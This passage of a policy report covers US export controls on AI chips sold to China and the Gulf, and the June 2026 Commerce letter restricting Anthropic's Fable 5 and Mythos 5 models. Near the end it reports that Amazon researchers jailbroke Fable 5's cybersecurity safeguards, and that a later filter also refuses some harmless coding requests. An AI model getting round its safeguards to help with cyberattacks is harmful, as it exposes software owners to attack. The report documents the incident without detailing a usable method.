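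As a result, an operator in Osaka now has a stronger legal reason than one in Virginia to find out who owns its customers. The arguments for this difference are that an American court can order a provider in Virginia to hand over records or cut off a customer, and that chips are harder to smuggle to China from a large American data center than from a warehouse in Johor. Neither advantage helps much once training is finished, because the customer can download the model as easily from Virginia as from Osaka.

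## Conditions on AI chips sold to China

Chinese companies can also buy American chips to install in China, but until recently BIS presumed it would deny such sales. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. Instead of presuming denial, it now reviews applications to export these chips and weaker ones to China and Macau case by case, as long as the applicant makes a series of certifications.

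### Which chips qualify

A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, is especially important for running finished models because the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights as it produces text.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory. By the figures in the makers' data sheets, it passes both tests and the B200 fails both:

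| Chip | TPP (limit 21,000) | Memory bandwidth in GB/s (limit 6,500) | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No, on both counts |

The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the number to fit that chip.

According to BIS's summary of the rule, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This would stop Nvidia from designing a new chip for China just under the limits. The regulation itself contains no such date, but its cap on exports, described below, has a similar effect because it allows no exports of a chip that has no American sales.

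### Who may be a party

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), reexports, exports from abroad and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial. So do sales to Chinese-owned companies in third countries. The table assumes the applicant provides every certification.

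| Sale of H200s | Review policy |
|---|---|
| From California to Tencent, a Chinese internet company, in Shenzhen | Case by case |
| From California to a Japanese company's data center in Shanghai | Case by case |
| From California to a Tencent subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| From a factory in Taiwan directly to Tencent in Shenzhen | Presumption of denial |
| From one company in Shenzhen to another | Presumption of denial |

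As a result, Tencent has a better chance of getting a license for Shenzhen than for Singapore, although US officials can probably inspect a building in Singapore more easily.

The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or WMD purposes. Companies on the Entity List, certain sanctioned parties and military end users may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.

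### What the applicant must certify

The main certifications have different purposes and depend on evidence from different companies:

| Certification | What it is meant to ensure | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US supply | American customers do not wait longer because of sales to China. | The applicant and the chip factory |
| 50 percent cap | China gets at most half as much of each chip's computing power as the United States. | The applicant |
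| Independent testing | The chips are no more powerful than the application states. | A laboratory in the United States |
| Customer identification and physical security | The buyer knows its customers and protects the chips. | The Chinese buyer |
| Remote access | Barred parties cannot use the chips or the models trained on them. | The Chinese buyer and its cloud customers |

The supply certification covers delays to American orders for any of the applicant's advanced chips, so a late B200 order would count. The applicant must also show that production for China will not take factory capacity from American customers. BIS can check this only if it knows what the factory would otherwise have made. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 and the B200 with closely related processes, so the promise is hard to keep during a shortage unless Nvidia has spare stock. The certification does not mention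 the supply of memory chips, which both products need.

The 50 percent cap limits total exports of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold 1.6 million H200s for American use, for example, it could export up to 800,000. The allowance will stop growing once American customers move to newer chips. The cap does not count computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad or get from smuggled chips. Nvidia also sells many chips through server makers, so it may not know exactly how many stayed in the United States.

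The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It checks every shipment but may test a sample of its choosing rather than every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason. Testing should catch a seller that ships the wrong model, but it might miss a few stronger chips in a large batch or a software limit that the buyer could later remove. Testing also cannot show who will use the chips.

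For customer identification, the applicant must obtain a description of the buyer's screening procedures and send it to BIS, along with a description of the physical security at the buyer's site. A buyer can write good procedures and not follow them, and the applicant may have no way to tell. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but it does not say how it would do this inside China.

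The remote access certification requires a list of intended cloud users located in, or belonging to companies from, China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries. A large Chinese cloud company would have to list most of its customers, and the list would soon be out of date.

A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to give barred parties direct or indirect access to any algorithm trained on the chips. This is hard to guarantee for a public chatbot, because a military unit could sign up under another name. The buyer must also promise not to pass model weights to undisclosed users. Read literally, that promise would stop a buyer such as Alibaba or Tencent from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s, since anyone could download it. A company that uses the chips only for its own work does not have to make either promise.

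ArentFox Schiff warns that even collecting the information for an application is costly.

### The 25 percent tariff

Trump had announced that the government would collect a fee, but the administration collects the money as a tariff on imports. It probably chose a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications.

Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The tariff covers chips such as the H200 and MI325X, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* says it applies only to chips not intended for use in the United States.

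A licensed H200 therefore takes an indirect route to China:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.
2. The importer brings it into the United States and pays 25 percent of its value.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
4. The exporter sends the chip to China under its license.

Shipping directly from Taiwan would avoid the tariff, but the license application would face a presumption of denial. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, a refund known as drawback. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) notes that the proclamation does not allow drawback for the chip tariff, so the government keeps $7,500 on a chip worth $30,000.

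The license and the tariff are legally separate. The BIS certifications do not mention the tariff, so an importer that underpaid it would violate customs law but not necessarily the license.

### What official records show

The best evidence on licenses comes from BIS records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on November 19, 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act.

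From December 2025 through May 2026, Nvidia and AMD applied to send 3,444,160 chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, or about 26 percent, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 막는다던 美⋯군사 연계 기업에도 칩 수출 허가*. Under the 50 percent cap, the companies would need to sell about 1.8 million of the same chips in the United States to ship everything BIS approved, and about 6.9 million to ship everything they asked for.

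The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four are now on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. 정 notes that only Tencent was on the list during the approval period. The Pentagon added the other three in June 2026. The list is separate from the Entity List and does not bar BIS from approving a license.

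The records also list companies that Nvidia proposed to involve in the sales. Mast's committee describes some of them as "possible chip-smuggling fronts". Two, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, were candidates to install data center equipment, and Nvidia rated the risk of diversion through them as low. The records do not show that either company diverted chips.

An export approval does not show that a sale took place. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed products from the H200's generation to China, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She said Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on October 25. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

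### What unnamed sources say

Much of what is known about deliveries and China's response comes from anonymous sources. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as still negligible. Reuters had earlier reported that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

China then began allowing some imports. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent would receive the first deliveries. The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The official total for Tencent is higher, possibly because it combines several licenses or includes AMD chips.

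The Chinese restriction leaves buyers few places to put the chips, since the American policy favors only end users in China or Macau. Buyers can satisfy both governments by putting them in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under the EAR. In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Other sources told Reuters that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

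These figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's. In Speedmatrix's order, H200 servers cost about $30,400 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 79,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $18 billion. Large sales in earlier quarters seem unlikely if deliveries were negligible in July. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sales, or the sources' estimate may be too high.

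Other reports raise doubts about how carefully BIS reviewed the applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the two companies had empty offices and unknown addresses. If so, BIS approved buyers with some of the warning signs it tells exporters to look for.

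The Commerce Department says it reviewed each application under the January rule's national security requirements. Nvidia says it received approvals only for limited quantities and under strict conditions.

### The arguments for and against selling

Supporters argue that sales to China help American companies stay ahead. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, had said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is strongest if Chinese developers would otherwise buy Chinese chips, giving Chinese chipmakers the money and customers they need to improve.

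Opponents say the chips would help China's military and AI developers. At a January hearing covered in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), Mast said that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), "the CCP would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that greater access could advance its military ambitions. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the committee then voted 42–2 for Mast's bill to restrict chip exports, which the White House opposed.

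After the November disclosure, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a proper security review, given that over 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies with alleged military links. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, called for Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify in public.

China's import limits weaken both arguments. Selling chips cannot keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology if their own government restricts purchases. The military risk is also smaller while most of the chips sit in Hong Kong, but Beijing could let them into the mainland at any time, and BIS would have few practical ways to get them back.

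## Conditions on AI data centers in the Gulf and other partner countries

The United States wants data centers with American chips built in the Gulf, on terms it sets. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Saudi Arabia, because both are in Country Group D:4. BIS can use those licenses to control who runs a data center, how the operator protects it and what the operator reports.

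BIS presumed approval for most such sales, but approvals were rare at first. Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to get licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List because of its links to Chinese companies. G42 denied the allegations and said it had sold its Chinese investments.

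That April, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed what they call an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding agreement between two private companies, which they wrote in close consultation with the American and Emirati governments. They also took suggestions from members of Congress in both parties. According to Microsoft, it requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards in these areas:

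- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on who their customers are

Microsoft says it has built a compliance system based on auditing standards. Microsoft and G42 have not published their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which customers it excludes, who does the audits or what happens after a breach. Microsoft has mixed incentives to enforce the agreement because it owns part of G42 and does business with it. BIS has separate power over both companies because it can refuse the next license.

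### Microsoft's licenses for the UAE

Microsoft received two sets of licenses for its own data centers. The first, which ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE* dates to 2024, allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. The second, approved in September 2025, covers much newer GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

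Some coverage confused these equivalents with actual chips. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that Microsoft could ship more than 60,000 Nvidia chips. The real number is probably far lower. Nvidia's figures for its GB300 systems work out to 15,000 trillion operations a second per chip at 4 bits without sparsity, or a TPP of 60,000. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992. If Microsoft used TPP to compare them, the calculation is:

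60,400 × 4,992 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 5,025 chips

The new licenses would bring Microsoft's total to 81,900 A100 equivalents, about 3.8 times what it had before.

Microsoft says it uses the chips to offer its own AI models and those from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. It also works with G42 to serve government bodies, businesses and consumers in the UAE. This describes what Microsoft does and may not match the limits in its licenses. Microsoft describes the conditions only as strong cybersecurity, national security and other technology requirements in the earlier licenses, and "updated and stringent technology safeguards" in the 2025 licenses.

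Fortune also noted that the deal seemed to contradict President Trump, who had just said in a television interview that other countries would not get the most advanced chips.

### The approvals for G42 and Humain

When Microsoft disclosed its licenses in early November 2025, Smith said that G42 had made "enormous progress" in setting up the systems it needed to comply with US law. Asked whether G42 would get the most advanced American chips directly, he said he thought that would be "part of G42's future".

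On November 19, the Commerce Department approved Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company may buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* lists only "rigorous security and reporting requirements" as conditions and does not explain them. BIS said it would monitor compliance.

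| Buyer | Approved | Amount | Who runs the chips | Who may use them | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UAE | 2024 | 21,500 A100 equivalents | Microsoft | Limits unpublished; Microsoft offers cloud services | Types of requirement only |
| Microsoft, UAE | September 2025 | 60,400 A100 equivalents | Microsoft | Limits unpublished; Microsoft offers cloud services | "Stringent" safeguards |
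| G42, UAE | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Not stated | Not stated | Security and reporting |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Not stated | Not stated | Security and reporting |

At 60,000 TPP per chip, each of the November approvals covers about 2.1 billion TPP, the equivalent of roughly 133,000 H100s. That is seven times as much as Microsoft's second set of licenses. The amount could be twice as large, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit that contains two AI chips, and the department did not say which it meant.

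The change in who buys the chips may matter more than the number sold. If Microsoft breaks a condition in Abu Dhabi, the US government can demand records from its American headquarters and fine it. G42 and Humain are also bound by their license conditions, but most of their staff and assets are outside American reach, so the US government's main threat against them is to cut off future supplies.

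### What the Gulf countries promised to invest

Investment is part of the wider bargain, though no published license requires it. In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and plans for a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The White House said the UAE had committed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

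That October, news reports said that BIS had approved some chips for American companies' projects in the UAE after the Emiratis made firm plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. If so, investment affected when BIS issued licenses. But a government's promise in a trade negotiation is different from a license condition. If the UAE falls behind on its investments, Washington can delay new licenses, but that would not necessarily mean G42 had violated the ones it already has.

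Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including $1.5 billion for its stake in G42 and over $10 billion in capital spending, largely on data centers. Microsoft stresses that it is not raising this money in the UAE.

### Approving the operator once

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can approve a foreign company in advance as a *validated end user*. Exporters can then ship agreed items to it under one general authorization instead of getting a license for each sale. BIS opened this program to data centers in October 2024. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* describes the aim as "quick and reliable" exports to trusted users.

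The process has four main steps:

1. The operator applies, describing its facilities, customers, ownership and security.
2. The host government assures the United States that the technology will be safe, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.
3. A committee that includes the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides whether to approve the operator.
4. After approval, exporters can ship the agreed items to the operator's listed sites. The operator has to keep records, report to BIS and admit American inspectors.

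Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe validated end user status as strict requirements "up front" in return for fewer licenses. This suits data centers, which usually buy their chips in stages over several years. Outsiders would also see more, because BIS publishes its list of validated end users, while individual licenses are confidential. The list shows which sites and items BIS has approved, but not everything an operator promised.

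The Bureau of Industry and Security can also revoke the status quickly. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew the status from chip plants in China that belonged, or had belonged, to Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix. The companies had 120 days before they needed individual licenses again. A data center in Riyadh could lose its status halfway through construction, so its lenders might reasonably assume the approval may not last.

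### How the AI Diffusion Rule would have expanded the program

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the data center program into universal and national versions as part of a worldwide system of limits. It also put all countries into three groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The first group was the United States and 18 close allies and partners, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could have bought chips for use within the group fairly freely. The last group, D:5 countries and Macau, would have faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India, were in between. BIS would have presumed approval for their imports up to a national quota and denied licenses beyond it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain.

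For a data center in the UAE, the rule offered four main routes:

| Route | Limit | Rough number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for small orders | 26.9 million TPP per company each year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | 790 million TPP for the whole country from 2025 through 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | About 5.06 billion TPP per company in each country by the end of 2027 | 320,000 |
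| Universal validated end user | 7 percent of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one such country | Depends on the company |

A government in the middle group could roughly double its national quota by signing a security agreement with the United States.

The *national* status was open to companies headquartered anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau. G42, for example, could have applied for the UAE and then separately for each other country where it wanted to build data centers. The *universal* status was for companies from the first group of countries, such as Microsoft. One approval would have let them build in most of the world, with limits on how much of their computing power they could place outside that group.

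An American cloud company with AI computing power equal to one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States, and at least 750,000 in the United States and the 18 other countries combined. It could have put no more than 70,000 in the UAE.

Both versions imposed baseline security duties, including meeting the standard that the US government uses for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud data. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives the duties' start date as January 15, 2026, eight months after most of the rule was due to apply. BIS abandoned enforcement long before then.

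G42's later approval for 2.1 billion TPP is about 2.7 times the UAE's whole quota under ordinary licenses, but it would have used only about 40 percent of the 2027 limit under the national route. The Trump administration therefore allowed an amount that the old rule could also have allowed, but through a private negotiation instead of published limits and security standards.

### What is left after November 2026

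The remote access rule removed the country groups, the quotas, and the exceptions for close allies and small orders. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and the exception for moving chips through the supply chain.

The status of the data center program is less clear. Gayed (2026) writes in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from § 748.15, which could mean the whole program or only the universal and national versions. The original program came from a separate 2024 rule, so repealing the AI Diffusion Rule would not automatically end it. BIS lists part 748 among the parts it amended but does not mention the program in its summary. An operator hoping to use the program would need to check the current wording of § 748.15 before preparing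 an application.

The exemption for American companies in Malaysia and four other countries does not cover the Gulf, where the ordinary license requirement still applies. Microsoft can receive chips in Johor, Malaysia, without a location-based license if the supplier files monthly reports. Gayed gives December 1 as the date of the first report. Microsoft would still need a license for the same chips in Abu Dhabi unless an exception applied.

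This is odd, since BIS added Malaysia because of its high diversion risk and calls the UAE a partner. But the arrangement gives BIS more control in the UAE, where it can write conditions into Microsoft's license. In Malaysia, BIS gets reports from the supplier but has no license to attach conditions to.

### The 2026 draft and the American AI Exports Program

In March 2026, news reports described a draft rule that would have applied the Gulf approach more widely. For purchases of 200,000 chips or more, officials were considering requiring foreign buyers to invest in American AI data centers or their governments to provide security guarantees. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft would have set lighter terms for smaller purchases, but it would have added investment as a possible condition.

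The Commerce Department withdrew the draft later that month, saying officials were still discussing how to formalize the approach from its Middle East agreements. The November rule, as the Bureau of Industry and Security summarizes it, includes neither an investment requirement nor a system of government guarantees, and both remain subject to negotiation.

The Commerce Department set up the American AI Exports Program after President Trump ordered it to do so on July 23, 2025. He released the AI Action Plan the same day, and the department later cited that plan in its G42 announcement. Under the program, groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centers, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications for particular countries. They must say who would build, own and operate the data centers. The government can support selected packages with diplomacy, loans and loan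 guarantees.

The order requires each package in the program to comply with export controls, so a group that wins support for a data center in Saudi Arabia would still need a license for its chips. The program's main advantage for BIS is that officials can discuss the operator and the security plan before anyone places a large order. But officials who have promoted a project may find it awkward to refuse the license.

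### Whether conditions can work in the Gulf

Supporters say that supplying chips to partner countries lets the United States spread its technology and supervise its use. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by building more capacity with partners abroad. In The National's *UAE secures Nvidia GPUs* (2025), one commentator welcomes a move from "blanket restriction to managed diffusion" and cites security guarantees Emirati officials have given Washington.

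Refusing export licenses might also reduce US influence. The Gulf governments have cheap energy, a lot of money and an interest in Chinese alternatives. If they built data centers with Chinese chips, BIS license conditions would not apply there. This risk depends on how many good chips China can spare for export, and Chinese developers have struggled to get enough themselves.

Critics worry that chips or computing power will reach China anyway. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft unveils US$15.2bil AI investments in UAE* (2025) reports that Washington shares this concern, even though it regards the UAE as a close ally. Smuggling the chips out of a large Gulf data center would be difficult. GB300s usually come in liquid-cooled racks of 72 that weigh more than a ton, and 35,000 chips would fill about 490 racks. An inspector with access to the building would notice if many racks were missing.

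Remote use is a bigger weakness. G42 could exceed the 12 million TPP threshold by renting 201 of its 35,000 chips to a Chinese company. Those chips would fill less than three racks. Because they would stay in the building, an inspector would need customer records and network logs to detect the rental, and the customer could hide its identity by renting through a company registered in another country. Access to a Gulf operator's records depends largely on the host government.

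The host government is not independent of the companies it would oversee. Sheikh Tahnoon holds senior positions in both the Emirati government and G42, and Saudi Arabia's crown prince chairs Humain. An assurance from either government is therefore partly a company's promise about itself. But these governments can make their companies obey, and they have much to lose if Washington stops allowing chip sales to them.

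The threat to stop chip sales is strongest while Gulf countries are still building data centers, because a data center needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. The threat will weaken as American companies come to depend on the sites, since cutting off a campus where OpenAI or Microsoft serves its own customers would hurt those companies too. BIS could do little about the chips already there, which would keep running for years.

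License conditions such as access controls and customer checks also cannot protect a data center from drone attacks. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain.

The case for the Gulf approvals is strongest where an American company runs the chips, keeps the customer records and can be punished in the United States. For G42 and Humain, the case depends on unpublished details, such as how often they must report, whether inspectors can arrive unannounced and who checks the customers. The Middle East Institute, which favors the exports, raises the idea of publishing the requirements. The government could publish them without naming customers or revealing how a building is guarded, and other countries would then know what they had to offer to get the same chips.

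## License requirements on AI models themselves

Chip controls limit who can train and run AI models, but they do not stop an American developer from giving a trained model to a foreign customer. The US government has tried to control models directly twice. In January 2025 BIS published, but never enforced, a rule on the weights of the largest models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and the company responded by turning off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

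### The weights rule that BIS never enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, put model weights on the US control list as ECCN 4E091 and introduced country quotas on chips. According to Perkins Coie, developers would have needed a license to send a model's weights anywhere in the world if they had trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations and had not published the weights. A developer running 20,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak rate would reach that threshold in just under five months. The National Law Review notes that the control also had its own foreign direct product rule, which would have brought some weights produced abroad under US law.

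Weights are much harder to stop at a border than chips. A model with one trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which fits on a portable drive and can cross a fast internet connection in a few hours. What matters more is where the copies sit and who guards them. License Exception AIA, short for Artificial Intelligence Authorization, set terms for this. Under the text in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, a company could receive controlled weights without a license if it met three conditions:

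- It had its headquarters, and any ultimate parent had its headquarters, in the United States or one of 18 close allies and partners.
- The company receiving the weights was outside the D:5 countries and Macau.
- It stored the weights in a facility that met three of the security guidelines BIS had written for validated end users. The facility did not need that status itself.

Microsoft could therefore have kept such weights in a secure data center in Johor, while a Malaysian-owned operator nearby would have needed a license to do the same.

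The exception also let companies from the allied group buy AI chips without a license if they certified that they would not, without BIS's permission, rent out the chips to train 4E091-class models for companies from outside the group. A German cloud company could have rented its chips to an Indian customer for running a model or training a small one, but not for training a frontier model. Suppliers had to send BIS the certification once a buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

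The exception was still in the published regulations on August 7, 2026, more than a year after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule then deleted 4E091, and no control list entry now names model weights. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, but they are probably EAR99, the class for items without their own entry. Weights made for a controlled product, such as a missile guidance system, might instead fall under that product's technology entry.

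If ordinary weights are EAR99, an American developer could generally send its best model to a commercial company in Malaysia, or even in China, without a license. It would need one if the recipient were on the Entity List or in a heavily sanctioned country such as Iran, or if the developer knew of a use that the catch-all controls prohibit. Developers probably keep weights in the United States more to protect their trade secrets than because of export law.

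### The letter of June 12, 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to a Mythos model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

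Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Broadly, a foreign person is either an individual who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or a company organized outside the United States. The requirement therefore applied to a customer in Toronto, an Indian engineer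 in Texas on a work visa and Anthropic's foreign researchers in San Francisco.

Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had turned both off for everyone by 10 p.m. It later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

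### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials saw a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the concern.

In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. The official also said the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made it possible to operate a "cyber weapon". Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest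 AI models* (2026) reported that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerability.

Trust between the administration and Anthropic had already suffered over Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied any link with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

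An export control makes more sense as a response to the worry about the partner list than to the jailbreak. If the jailbreak could get Fable to help with cyberattacks, an American criminal could use it too, and the letter did not restrict American users.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and had exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that requiring everyone to withdraw models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

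Later testing supported the company on the narrow point that the reported jailbreak added little to what attackers already had. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The testing did not rule out a worse jailbreak, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

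The two sides also give different accounts of the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved it. That could be true even if officials later asked for a pause, since Amazon's report came after the launch.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick eased the requirement in a second letter on June 26 and removed it on June 30.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
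|---|---|---|
| June 12 | License required for all foreign persons | License required for all foreign persons |
| June 26 | No license for named organizations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No license required | No license required |

The June 26 letter cleared more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). American organizations needed an exemption mainly because of their foreign staff. Once Lutnick had exempted those employees, Anthropic could give a whole bank or power company access to Mythos 5 without checking each employee's citizenship. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

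On June 30 Lutnick confirmed on X that the department had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and alert officials to malicious use (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

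These commitments resemble license conditions but do not seem to belong to any license. General Prohibition Nine forbids violating a license's conditions, so it would probably not apply if Anthropic broke one of these commitments. The government could instead send another letter.

### The power to send the letter

The letter was lawful as it applied to ordinary customers only if the Commerce Department had a power that covered the case, the EAR could control an AI model, and using a model over the internet counted as an export.

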